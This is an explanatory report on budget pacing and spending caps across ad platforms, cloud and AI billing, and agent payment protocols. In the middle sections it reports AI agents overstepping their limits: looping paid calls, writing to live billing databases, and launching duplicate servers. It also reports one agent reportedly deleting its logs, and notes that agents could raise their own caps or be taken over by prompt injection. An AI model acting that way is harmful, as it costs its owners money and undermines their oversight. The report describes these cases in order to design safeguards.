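Throttling means entering a campaign in only a share of the auctions. A well-known example is the system LinkedIn engineers described in 2014. Such a system compares the campaign's actual spending with a plan for the day, then lowers the share of auctions it enters if spending is ahead of the plan and raises it if spending is behind. A campaign that planned to spend $20 by noon but has spent $24 might have its share cut from 50% to 45%. *Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that LinkedIn planned to use up the budget in 22 hours and removed all pacing for the last two, so that any leftover money would be spent quickly.

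*Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), a survey of the field, summarises a more exact way to choose the share of auctions to enter, proposed by Lee and colleagues. The method divides the day into time slots and gives each slot part of the budget. Spending in a slot is proportional to the number of ad requests, the share of auctions entered and the share of those won. Suppose a campaign entered 30% of auctions in the last slot and spent $3, and the plan for the next slot is $2. If nothing else changes, the software should enter 20%. If the forecast is for twice as many requests, it should enter 10%.

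Throttling is simple and doesn't change the bid, but if the software skips auctions at random, it misses cheap ad slots as often as expensive ones.

### Bidding less

With bid scaling, a campaign enters every suitable auction with a reduced bid, so it tends to win the cheaper ads. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes this as Meta's default method. Meta also offers "accelerated delivery", which always bids the advertiser's maximum and may exhaust the budget before the day ends.

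Gaitonde and colleagues give a standard algorithm for it. Let *v* be the most that an ad is worth to the advertiser, and *m* a number that starts at zero. The software bids *v*/(1 + *m*), or whatever is left of the budget if that is less. After each auction, it updates *m*:

new *m* = old *m* + step size × (amount spent − target spend per auction)

The target is the budget divided by the number of auctions. The software keeps *m* between zero and a fixed maximum, and it stops bidding when the budget is gone.

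With a budget of $50 for 1,000 auctions, the target is 5 cents per auction. If an ad is worth 60 cents, *m* is 0.5 and the step size is 0.2, the software bids 60/(1 + 0.5) = 40 cents. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the software wins and that bid is 30 cents, *m* rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.55, and the next bid for an equally valuable ad falls to about 38.7 cents. If the software loses, *m* falls to 0.49 and the next bid rises to about 40.3 cents.

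A win at this price raises *m* by 0.05 and a loss lowers it by 0.01, so the bid settles where the campaign wins about one auction in six. At 30 cents per win, the campaign spends an average of 5 cents per auction, which is the target.

Balseiro and Gur (2019) introduced this kind of strategy in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* and proved several results about it for second-price auctions. The clearest applies when rivals' bids always come from the same probability distribution. As the number of auctions grows, the strategy's average result then approaches the best any strategy could have achieved. Gaitonde and colleagues report that the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of auctions, so 100 times as many auctions produce about ten times the total shortfall, or a tenth as much per auction.

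No strategy can guarantee this if rivals' bids may follow any pattern, because there is no way to know whether to spend now or wait for cheaper ads. Balseiro and Gur proved that their strategy achieves the best possible guarantee in that case. Under further assumptions about the market, they also showed that if every bidder uses this strategy, the bids stabilize, and in large markets no advertiser gains much by switching to another.

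These theorems concern how well the campaign spends its money. The algorithm prevents overspending with a much simpler rule, that a bid can never exceed the remaining budget. Since the winner never pays more than its bid, total spending can't exceed the budget.

The algorithm also avoids running out of money too early. Gaitonde and colleagues quote a bound on how early this can happen. With the same target and step size, but a million auctions, a budget of $50,000, ads worth at most $1 and a maximum of 19 for *m*, the money is guaranteed to last until at least the final 1,920 auctions.

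More recently, Gaitonde and colleagues studied what happens when many such programs compete. In a paper revised in December 2025, they proved that if all advertisers use this algorithm or one of several similar ones, the total value of the ads to the advertisers who win them is at least half of what the best possible allocation would achieve, minus an error that becomes relatively small over many auctions. Each advertiser's value counts toward the total only up to its budget. The result holds even if the bids never settle down.

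It also holds for first-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids. But *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) points out that scaling every bid by the same factor is no longer the best strategy there, because a bidder who pays its own bid has a reason to bid low even with plenty of money left.

### Why campaigns still overshoot

The algorithm subtracts each payment before the next auction. Real advertising systems often can't determine the cost until much later, because many charge for clicks or sales rather than for showing the ad. After a campaign stops at its limit, people can still click on ads already on their screens.

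The delivery company DoorDash charges restaurants and brands for an ad only when a customer clicks on it and then places an order. Garg and colleagues, who worked on its advertising system, found that large advertisers' campaigns overspent their goals by about 11.5% in the last week of May 2024 and by nearly 25% in the first week of June. DoorDash took the excess from the advertiser's monthly budget, so a campaign could run out of money before the end of the month and show no ads for days.

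DoorDash had copied LinkedIn's rush of spending at the end of the day, which made overspending worse because a campaign that spends faster goes further past its limit during the same delay. If orders arrive half an hour after clicks, a campaign spending $2 an hour passes its limit by about $1, but one spending $20 an hour in a final rush passes it by about $10.

The engineers started the rush later for campaigns with a history of overspending and phased it in over an hour. With the example settings in their paper, the rush would start at 8:24 p.m. for a campaign that usually overspends by 3%, and at about 10 p.m. for one that overspends by 25%. In a one-week experiment, they split each campaign's budget between the old method and the new one. Average overspending fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. They acknowledge that statistically significant results are hard to get with so few advertisers, but the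 drop is consistent with the explanation.

A platform could also reserve money for ads it has already shown, but reserving the full possible charge for each ad would be impractical. If each ad has a 1% chance of leading to a $2 charge, full reservations would freeze a $50 campaign after 25 ads, even though the expected cost of those ads is only 50 cents. Reserving the expected cost is more sensible, much as US brokers may discount open orders by the chance that they will execute. The campaign would then overshoot only when ads did better than predicted.

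Large platforms have a further problem in that many servers bid for the same campaign at once. Microsoft's *Daily Pacing*, a help page for ad buyers, explains that the system gives each of its thousands of bidding servers part of the budget and adjusts the pace about every 15 minutes. If 1,000 servers share a $50 budget, each gets 5 cents. An excess of one cent at each server adds up to $10, or 20% of the budget. (AI agents that share a budget face the same difficulty.)

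If an advertiser widens the audience or raises its bids, Microsoft's software may keep using the old rate of purchases for another 20 to 40 minutes. Most budget changes take effect within five minutes, but in isolated cases they take up to four hours. When a small budget runs out too fast, Microsoft first suggests increasing it, which would help the software but means buying more ads. Microsoft also suggests lowering bids and narrowing the audience.

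### Meta's fault of April 2023

On Sunday 23 April 2023, a fault at Meta caused many campaigns to spend a day's budget in a few hours. It began at around 2 a.m., according to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*. Meta blamed a technical issue that caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns aimed at certain sales objectives.

AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn't) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* reported that cost caps had stopped working. Many advertisers had set very high daily budgets so that a good sales day wouldn't be cut short, and relied on the caps to limit spending on ordinary days. One seller of homemade clothes usually spent $50 to $150 on a Sunday but had a daily budget of $10,000. On the Sunday of the error, she spent $12,500 and got almost nothing for it.

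Her loss was exactly 125% of her daily budget, the most that Meta allowed at the time. The daily limit had worked, but she had set it about 100 times higher than her normal spending. Meta told Gizmodo that it had no evidence of any campaign passing the 125% limit, although some advertisers reportedly paid more than double what they had agreed to. Meta now allows spending up to 75% over the daily budget, so the same settings would permit a loss of $17,500.

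The faulty campaigns also bid against each other. In Varos analytics data on 3,000 advertisers, about 36% saw the price of showing an ad at least double, according to MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*. One online shop's $13,000 budget was gone in three hours without any results, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. AdExchanger put the total at tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions, but didn't explain how it reached this estimate.

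Meta handled refunds case by case. Some advertisers received money from 12 May, in amounts that varied for no clear reason, according to Bloomberg reporters quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads*. Six agency executives told AdExchanger that advertisers could expect about half to two-thirds of the day's spending back, probably as credit for more ads. The clothes seller's first request was rejected within days, and she was borrowing to cover the shortfall. An earlier AdExchanger article, *More Than A Bug*, had warned that Meta was unlikely to refund ads shown within an advertiser's caps, even if they produced few sales. A loose budget can therefore allow the loss and also make a refund less likely, because the spending looks authorised.

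A daily budget of $1,000 would have limited her loss to $1,250, but it would also have stopped her ads on the few days when she profitably spent more than $5,000. A software circuit breaker that paused the campaign after $300 of spending without a sale would have suited her better. If the $12,500 was spent evenly over three hours and the sales data were ten minutes old, the breaker would have stopped the campaign at about $1,000. The software would have to run outside Meta's system, for the same reason that a price floor is safer outside the program that calculates the price.

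A spending limit on her company card would have been less useful. Ad platforms often charge after showing the ads, so a declined card can stop further ads, but the advertiser still owes for those already shown.

### Letting an AI agent run the campaign

Some companies now sell AI software that manages campaigns across several platforms. Ryze AI's sales page, *Google Ads daily and monthly budget pacing rules*, advertises automated pacing on Google, Meta and five other platforms, and claims more than 2,000 marketers as users. Good public evidence on how often such software overspends is hard to find.

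A campaign's budget doesn't limit an agent that can edit it. The owner could cap the size of each change, but a rule that allows increases of 20% a day would let a $50 budget grow to $179 in a week. The owner therefore also needs a fixed ceiling that the agent can't edit.

Frequent changes are a problem even when small. Meta advises advertisers to change a bid or budget no more than two or three times a day, because its software needs time to learn the best new bid. An agent that changes bids or budgets every few minutes in response to sales figures could prevent the pacing from ever settling.

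### When the seller enforces the limit

Chen notes that companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn sell advertising space and also run the software that bids for it on the advertiser's behalf. These platforms earn money when their customers spend more, unless they have agreed to cover spending over the limit, whereas a US broker that controls its customers' trading limits risks losing money if those limits fail.

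A platform can serve its own interests without exceeding an advertiser's budget. *Analysis of a Learning Based Algorithm for Budget Pacing* (2022) describes a way to do this when the budget is too small for smooth pacing. The software uses an inflated "virtual budget", so it bids too high and exhausts the real budget early. The advertiser then needs a larger budget next time. With a real budget of $50 and a virtual one of $100, the advertiser still pays no more than $50 but buys at higher prices. This would be hard to detect from outside, because a budget can also run out early when the audience is large.

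*Pacing with ROI* proposes algorithms, tested on eBay's search ads, that respect the advertiser's budget and required return but also meet minimum spending constraints set by the platform. These minimums serve the platform's interests, though an advertiser might accept one in return for better placement. They can lead the software to keep buying when the advertiser would rather wait.

There are still good arguments for letting platforms manage budgets. Gaitonde and colleagues point out that a platform has detailed market data advertisers lack. It also has some reason to treat advertisers well, since those who lose money may leave, though few can easily leave Google or Meta. Charging only for sales, as DoorDash does, aligns the platform's interests more closely with advertisers' interests, but DoorDash's advertisers still paid for the overshoot out of their monthly budgets.

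Google's promise to absorb spending above its limits is a better safeguard, because slow or inaccurate counting then costs Google money. But Google also sets those limits. Until October 2017, it could bill at most 20% more than the daily budget on any one day. Optmyzr's *AdWords can now spend twice your daily budget* explains that Google used to credit advertisers for clicks beyond that allowance, but could now bill for them up to twice the daily budget. Optmyzr, which sells ad management software, considered the change reasonable because it brings monthly spending closer to what the advertiser asked for.

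An advertiser that can't afford more than $50 on any day can enforce that limit on most Google campaigns by setting a daily budget of $25, which also lowers the monthly maximum from $1,520 to $760.

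## Cloud and AI usage bills: from warning e-mails to hard caps

Google absorbs the cost of ad clicks beyond its published limits, but for years neither Google nor Amazon gave cloud computing customers similar protection. Cloud companies rent out servers, storage and software, and usually send the bill afterwards. Customers could ask for an e-mail when spending passed a chosen amount, but their services kept running and adding to the bill. Both companies introduced caps in 2026, a year in which AI agents and thieves ran up large bills within hours.

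### Why there was no cut-off

Under metered billing, the customer pays for each unit used, such as an hour of server time or a gigabyte of storage. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. If those prices are $5 and $25 per million tokens, a request with 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out costs 15 cents.

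Adding up the whole bill takes longer because the provider has to combine an account's records from what may be dozens of services in several countries, and apply discounts and free allowances. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, cost data can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). AWS's budget alerts use the same data, so if a faulty program spends $100 an hour, its owner may not receive an alert set at $100 until the program has spent $2,500.

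AWS also lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, such as stopping certain servers. These actions are just as late as the alerts.

A late cut-off would still limit the damage, but it can also do harm, such as closing a shop by switching off its servers. Storage is harder to cap because stored data costs money even when nobody uses it. Suppose a photo service keeps 10,000 gigabytes at 2 cents a gigabyte per month. After the service reaches its cap, the photos still cost $200 a month, so the provider has to delete them, charge for them anyway or bear the cost itself. Google used to show customers how to write a program that disconnected a project from billing when a budget alert arrived, but warned that this would shut down everything in the project and might permanently delete some of it.

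These difficulties don't fully explain why caps are missing. Microsoft has long limited spending on cloud accounts that run on free credit, stopping their services when the credit runs out. It didn't offer the same limit to ordinary paying customers, which suggests the decision was partly commercial.

### Two agents and their bills

The most expensive well-sourced case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold the incident in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

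A financial-services company used an AI agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and costing about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

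The average call cost about $3.30, and the agent spent at least $830 a minute. No alert based on day-old data could have arrived in time. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues that the agent lacked a ceiling on total spending and on the rate of calls, which the software should have checked before each call. A limit of 200 calls an hour would have stopped the agent at roughly $670. The throttle that European rules require of trading firms would also have suited this fault, since the agent was repeating the same failed task.

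Churchill also writes that no amount of adversarial testing would have found the problem, because nobody attacked the agent. But the company might have exposed the loop by feeding the agent a corrupted record before giving it access to real accounts.

The second case began on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet connections. Lan Tian (2026) described it in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a personal blog post filed under "Fun". Someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network to see which services its computers offered. According to InfoQ's summary, the agent decided that it needed five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, as well as other equipment to share the load. It then applied its setup instructions repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole system each time.

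The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends a rule that stops agents from launching expensive types of server. That would have helped, but server size was probably the smaller part of the problem. At AWS's list price of a little over $2 an hour, five servers of this kind cost about $260 a day, so most of the bill must have come from the duplicates, the other equipment and data traffic. The account also needed a hard limit on how many servers could run at once, because an agent restricted to small servers can still launch hundreds of them.

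The evidence for a third incident is much weaker. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that an OpenAI coding agent turned one request to check a product's interface into 826 tasks. The $78,000 figure is an estimate, Cross doesn't name the user, and the agent reportedly deleted most of its logs. If the account is accurate, the user had no spending cap and the agent had no limit on how many tasks it could start.

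### Stolen access

Attackers can run up the same kind of bill. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. The attackers had copied access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through AWS.

The agency had built a chatbot on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected it to cost less than $100. But its keys worked for every model that AWS offered. Restricting them to Haiku would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. If the thieves used a model that costs five times as much as Haiku, the same amount of usage on Haiku would still have cost $2,800.

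Larger companies have lost more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost to victims in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), which draws on the same research, reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases.

In the past, a thief with stolen cloud access might have had to run servers for days to mine cryptocurrency. Stolen access to an AI model is easier to sell, because the thief needs no servers and the buyer can start sending requests at once, which leaves the victim much less time to react.

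InfoQ recommends alerts on actions instead of costs. AWS records the launch of a server or a call to a model within minutes, long before the charge appears in the billing data. In the DN42 case, such an alert could have saved most of the money. It would have helped less with the accounting agent, which could spend more than $4,000 in the five minutes someone might take to read it and respond. When money is being spent that quickly, software has to respond to the alert.

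### The caps of 2026

In July 2026, Google Cloud introduced Spend Caps, which let a customer set a monthly maximum for specific services within a project (a group of cloud resources that the customer manages together). AWS followed on 16 September with a monthly spend limit for a whole project. When the project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month. Willison (2026) quotes both announcements in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* and notes that AWS was at first releasing its limit to only a limited number of customers.

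The two designs fail in different ways. Suppose a small company runs a shop and an AI chatbot in the same project. With Google's version, it can cap the chatbot's AI service at $200 and leave the shop's database uncapped. The shop then keeps running if the chatbot has a fault, but a fault in the database can still run up a bill of any size. With AWS's version, a $500 limit covers both, so a fault in the chatbot can shut down the shop. The company can avoid this by putting the chatbot in its own project. Neither cap covers what an agent spends in another project or with another provider.

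Customers can't tell much from a monthly cap about how quickly the provider will enforce it. A $1,000 cap based on day-old data would not have saved any of the $50,000 that the accounting agent spent, because the whole episode lasted less than an hour. Customers need to know how old the data behind a cap can be, and whether the provider covers any spending above the cap, as Google does for ad clicks. If it doesn't, they may have to ask for a reduction, as the DN42 operator did, with no guarantee of getting one.

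The customer sets the cap and can presumably raise it. As with advertising budgets, a cap doesn't limit an agent that can edit it, so the permission to change it should belong to an account the agent can't use.

After a pause, somebody should also find the fault before the next month begins, or the loop may start again with a fresh allowance. A paused customer must still be able to delete servers and cancel jobs, for the same reason that exchanges should always accept cancellations.

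### Prepaid credit and the automatic refill

AI model providers have had a simpler kind of cap for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers buy credit in advance, and each provider rejects requests when the credit runs out. A developer who buys $100 of credit can therefore lose about $100. The cut-off can be late, and OpenAI has warned that an account can end up with a negative balance, which it deducts from the next purchase. Anthropic also lets organisations set monthly limits for individual "workspaces", so a company can give an experimental agent a small allowance. The agent can't change that limit with the ordinary key it uses to call the model.

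Developers don't want their products to stop when their credit runs out, so both companies offer an automatic refill. A customer might set it to buy another $100 whenever the balance falls below $10. A program that spends as fast as the accounting agent did, about $14 a second, would use up $100 in seven seconds. The refill would then buy another $100, and so on until the card's limit or the bank's fraud checks stopped the charges.

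When automatic refill is on, the balance limits only the size of each credit purchase. Spending triggers the next purchase, so the program can raise its own limit by spending. A monthly maximum on refills restores the cap. If the maximum is three refills, the developer could lose about $400 in a month, including the original credit. If the provider doesn't offer this setting, the developer can pay with a virtual card that has its own monthly limit. Having a person approve each refill is safer, but if the credit runs out overnight, the product may be offline until morning.

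### Should the cap be there by default?

All of these controls work only if somebody switches them on. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argued in October 2026 that services which charge by usage should have a hard cap from the start. He writes that coding agents have made it much easier to create software that calls paid services, including for people with little experience of such bills. A warning e-mail doesn't help a user who is asleep while the program spends thousands of dollars.

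Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. The usual objection to hard caps is that businesses would rather pay a large bill than have their applications fail. Customers with that preference could tick a prominent box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges.

He offers no evidence for what most businesses prefer, and their preferences surely vary. A shop that makes $2,000 an hour in profit loses $10,000 in a five-hour outage, and some customers may not come back. A cap is also most likely to stop a healthy shop on its busiest day. A hobby project loses almost nothing in an outage, but a $10,000 bill could be a disaster for its owner.

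The case for making the cap the default doesn't depend on which group is larger. A business with that much at stake probably has staff who will read the notice and tick the box, so it can fix a wrong default in a minute. Without a default cap, a hobbyist may not know the danger exists until the bill arrives.

Choosing the default amount is harder, and Willison doesn't suggest one. Stripe starts new cards at $500 a day, but a single amount for every cloud customer would be too low for many companies and too high for the agency that normally paid $15 a month. A default of ten times a customer's usual bill would have capped that agency at about $150. New customers would need a fixed amount because they have no usual bill. Growing companies would need a warning well before they reached the cap. Capping AI calls and new servers while leaving existing websites and databases running would answer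 much of the objection about outages.

### A company's own gateway

A company can also build the limits itself, in a gateway that every request to an AI model must pass through. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe one they built at the payments company PayPal. More than 12,000 developers use it, and it handles about 200 billion tokens a day.

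When a response ends, the gateway calculates its cost without waiting for the provider's bill. It multiplies the number of tokens of each type by their price and adds the result to the running total for that user and model, so its spending data lag by about one request. In a benchmark of its main functions, the gateway typically added 4 milliseconds before a request went out.

Each budget rule specifies a group of users, a set of models, a period, an amount and what happens when spending reaches that amount. Under a typical pair of rules, the system e-mails the user at 90% of a monthly allowance, then blocks requests and sends a second e-mail at 100%. The block applies only to the models the budget covers, so someone who has used up the allowance for the most expensive models can keep working with others. The block ends when the new month starts.

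A third kind of rule pauses a user for a fixed number of hours. It triggers only once per period, so a user who returns after the pause isn't immediately stopped again.

The paper leaves out PayPal's actual amounts, so suppose that an employee may spend $500 a month, and that spending $50 in a day triggers a four-hour pause. At 6 p.m. on the first day of the month, the employee's coding agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $2 a minute. The events are then:

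| Time | What happens | Spent so far |
|---|---|---:|
| 6:25 p.m. | First pause, with an e-mail | $50 |
| 10:25 p.m. | The agent resumes | $50 |
| Midnight | A new day begins, so the pause can trigger again | $240 |
| 12:25 a.m. | Second pause, with an e-mail | $290 |
| 4:25 a.m. | The agent resumes | $290 |
| 5:45 a.m. | Warning at 90% | $450 |
| 6:10 a.m. | Block at 100% | $500 |

If nobody reads the e-mails, the pauses save no money, because the agent still spends the full $500. They do delay the block by eight hours, and an employee who sees the first message can limit the loss to $50. The warning at 90% helps someone whose spending rises over weeks, but not the owner of a runaway program, because it comes only 25 minutes before the block. With pauses but no block, the agent could keep spending indefinitely, apart from a daily pause.

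PayPal's rules for changing a limit avoid some of the mistakes that banks and brokers made. The person in charge of a business unit's budget can request a higher cap, but a central administrator has to agree unless PayPal allows automatic approval, and nobody can approve their own request. Employees whose usage qualifies can move to a larger allowance through self-service, and the increase expires automatically, unlike the threshold Citigroup relaxed during the pandemic.

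New budgets first run in "shadow mode", in which the gateway works out whom it would have blocked but lets the requests through. A new budget counts spending from earlier in the same period, so without this step it could block people as soon as it took effect. If the gateway can't evaluate an enforced spending rule, it refuses the request.

Spending can still exceed the limit because the gateway records each request's cost only after the response. Suppose the employee has spent $495 of the $500 and the agent sends 100 requests at once, each costing $1. All of them can pass the check before any has added to the total, which then reaches $595. Reserving the cost of each request before sending it would prevent this.

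The personal budgets also cover only requests made for a particular employee. PayPal governs business applications separately, through their registration, so an unattended agent like the one in the accounting case might not be covered by a personal budget. For work that runs on behalf of several people, a platform can attach a signed budget to the whole workflow, in addition to each person's own. Since the gateway handles only calls to AI models, it could not have stopped the DN42 agent from renting servers.

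## Payment permissions for AI agents: mandates, capped tokens and wallet rules

PayPal's gateway limits what an agent costs to run, but an agent that shops also needs permission to pay other businesses. The people who designed card systems assumed that a person would approve each purchase. Clicking "buy" is evidence that the person accepted the item, the shop and the price. If an agent buys with nobody present, the shop can't tell whether the owner wanted the goods, the agent misinterpreted its instructions, or a criminal has taken control of the agent.

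Asking the owner to approve every payment would restore that evidence but remove much of the benefit of having an agent. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* points out that approving a tiny payment by hand can cost more than the payment itself. If an agent buys 1,000 pieces of data at 4 cents each, an owner who takes five seconds over each approval spends more than 80 minutes approving $40 of payments. Several payment systems therefore let the owner give permission in advance, within limits.

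### Running shoes under $120, this week

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and later handed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy.

The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) had three mandates. An intent mandate described what the user wanted, a cart mandate listed the exact goods and price, and a payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two mandates in the current version, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each starts as an "open" set of conditions, and the agent "closes" it by attaching it to a particular order.

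Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $120 this week. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts the conditions: one pair from a list of acceptable products, two permitted shops, a maximum of $120, and an expiry on Sunday night.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the conditions to the user. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model in it, for example in a phone's wallet app. The user approves with a fingerprint, and the software signs both open mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other program can use them.
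3. On Thursday a pair on the list drops to $109, with $6 for delivery. The shop signs a checkout for $115, and the agent signs closed mandates for that order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details. The provider checks the signatures, the amount and the shop, then releases a payment token for this order.
5. The shop checks the goods against the checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the money. Both return signed receipts.

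If a checker doesn't recognise one of the conditions, it has to treat that condition as failed. The results for six possible errors are:

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| The order comes to $1,200 | The credential provider must refuse it |
| The agent orders a week late | The mandates have expired |
| The agent picks a pair that isn't on the list | The shop must refuse it |
| The agent orders a second pair | The agent's own software must refuse, and the payment companies may |
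| The agent picks an unsuitable pair from the list, at $119 | The order goes through |
| The agent pays $119 for a pair that costs $85 elsewhere | The order goes through |

The protection against a second order is weaker than it should be. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tells the shopping agent not to reuse the open mandates until it has a receipt rejecting the first order. The documentation suggests that ordinary code, rather than the language model, should guard the agent's signing key. But credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping orders without being required to. The documentation also assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text takes control of a model, and tells everyone to treat agents as potential attackers. If the agent's provider wrote the guard badly, the user could pay $230 for two pairs despite a $120 limit.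 AP2 also has a budget condition that requires the checker to add up earlier payments, but it is meant for mandates that allow repeat purchases.

A limit can also be wrong before any agent uses it if software confuses cents with dollars. AP2 defines the maximum amount in cents, and one of its samples writes $200 as 20000, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the agent's software writes 12000 for $120 and a credential provider treats the number as dollars, the cap becomes $12,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a dollar amount into a field for index units.

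### How a mandate describes the right shoes

No credential provider can test whether something is a good running shoe, so the agent has to turn the request into a list of product numbers. If it includes a trail shoe by mistake, the user has to notice on the approval screen. Citigroup's confirmation box and Anthropic's test with programmers both suggest that many users will miss such mistakes.

The first version of AP2 kept the user's request in ordinary words and let the shop interpret it. Its example was two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible, for up to $1,000. A seller with three suitable kinds of seat could ask the user to choose, or sell the cheapest that qualified. The current version still lets a shop go back to the user with questions. These can help the shop avoid returns, but each one risks losing the sale.

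For privacy, AP2 shows the list of goods to the shop and the payment conditions to the credential provider. AP2 therefore relies on the shop to check the goods, even though the shop earns money if the order goes through. A shop that ignored the list would at least leave signed evidence against itself.

### Tokens for one seller

Stripe and OpenAI took a simpler approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy from shops inside a conversation with an AI assistant. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the protocol uses a shared payment token, which stands for the buyer's card without revealing the card number. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires or the agent revokes it. Stripe enforces these limits when the seller tries to charge the token.

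With a $115 token, the shoe shop can't charge $1,200, and a thief who copies the token can't spend it elsewhere. But the agent sets the maximum itself to match the order total. If it has put ten pairs in the basket, it creates a token for the price of ten pairs and the payment succeeds. The token protects the buyer from the seller, but the user's own $120 limit needs a separate control, such as a mandate or a card limit. Some tokens also have an allowance that resets at a regular interval, according to a Stripe software reference, so they have the same weakness as any budget that renews.

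Stripe can send the seller risk scores with the token, including one for the likelihood that a bot is using it. That score is hard to interpret when an agent makes the purchase, because legitimate agents are also bots.

Visa and Mastercard also give agents card tokens. Visa's program, announced in April 2025, lets cardholders set spending limits and conditions for an agent, which Visa can apply when a payment request arrives. Visa can see the agent's purchases at every shop, so it could block a second pair of shoes bought elsewhere, which isn't possible with a token for one seller. Companies already use virtual cards in a similar way. With both, an ordinary payment request doesn't identify the goods, so the network couldn't tell that the agent had bought the wrong shoes.

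### Deposits for payments of a few cents

Agents also buy things that cost too little for card payments, such as a single database query. The x402 protocol, named after the web's "402 Payment Required" message, is designed for these purchases. A website replies to the agent's request with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the agent resends the request with the payment attached.

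Originally, the price was fixed in advance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes a newer option in which the agent authorizes a ceiling and the seller charges for what the agent used. The ceiling applies to each request, so with a 50-cent ceiling, 10,000 requests could cost $5,000 unless a separate limit caps the total.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026, can do this with a deposit. MPP's *Sessions* gives the example of a buyer who locks up $10 to use a language model priced at $0.000025 per token of text. As the text arrives, the buyer's software signs vouchers, each stating the total owed so far. After 100,000 tokens, the latest voucher is for $2.50. If the buyer stops there, the seller collects $2.50 and the buyer gets $7.50 back. The deposit would run out at 400,000 tokens.

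Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares the deposit to the hold a fuel pump places on a card. The deposit is a stricter limit. A pump can charge more than it reserved, but an MPP seller can collect only what the buyer signed for, and never more than the deposit within one session.

A buyer can have many sessions, though. The documentation warns that the deposit limit applies to each payment channel, not to the total across replacement channels. A program with a $1 limit that opens a new channel whenever the old one runs out can spend $50 through 50 channels. Tempo also suggests that an agent in charge of several others should open a session with each one. With ten sub-agents and a $10 deposit in each session, the owner's exposure is $100.

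Channels don't expire, so a forgotten deposit stays locked until someone closes the channel. If the seller has disappeared, the buyer can request a close and withdraw the money after 15 minutes.

### Rules in the wallet

A limit on the wallet covers everything the agent pays from it, whoever the seller is. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers agent wallets with caps per payment, day, week and month, and refuses any transfer that would exceed a cap. An owner who sets no limit gets a default of 100 USDC a month, about $100. The owner can also restrict the wallet to approved recipients.

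Circle acknowledges a gap in these rules. On many blockchains, a wallet's owner can grant another program an allowance, which is permission to withdraw up to a set amount later. Circle counts a new allowance in full against the cap as soon as the agent requests it, which is the right way to measure exposure. But an allowance granted before the rules existed stays valid, and the other program can use it without going through Circle. An owner who once approved $5,000 for a currency exchange still has $5,000 at risk under a $100 cap, if the wallet holds that much.

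To change a rule, someone has to enter a code that Circle sends by e-mail. This works well if only the owner can read that mailbox. But many people let their agents read their e-mail, and such an agent could approve an increase to its own spending limit.

AWS checks each payment just before the wallet signs it. A developer opens a payment session with a maximum amount and an expiry time, and AWS rejects any payment that would take the session past its maximum. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives the example of $100 for 60 minutes. The amount is optional, so a careless developer can create a session that limits only time. AWS also has a setting that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default limit. If a new $100 session started every hour, an agent could spend $2,400 in a day without exceeding the maximum for any session.

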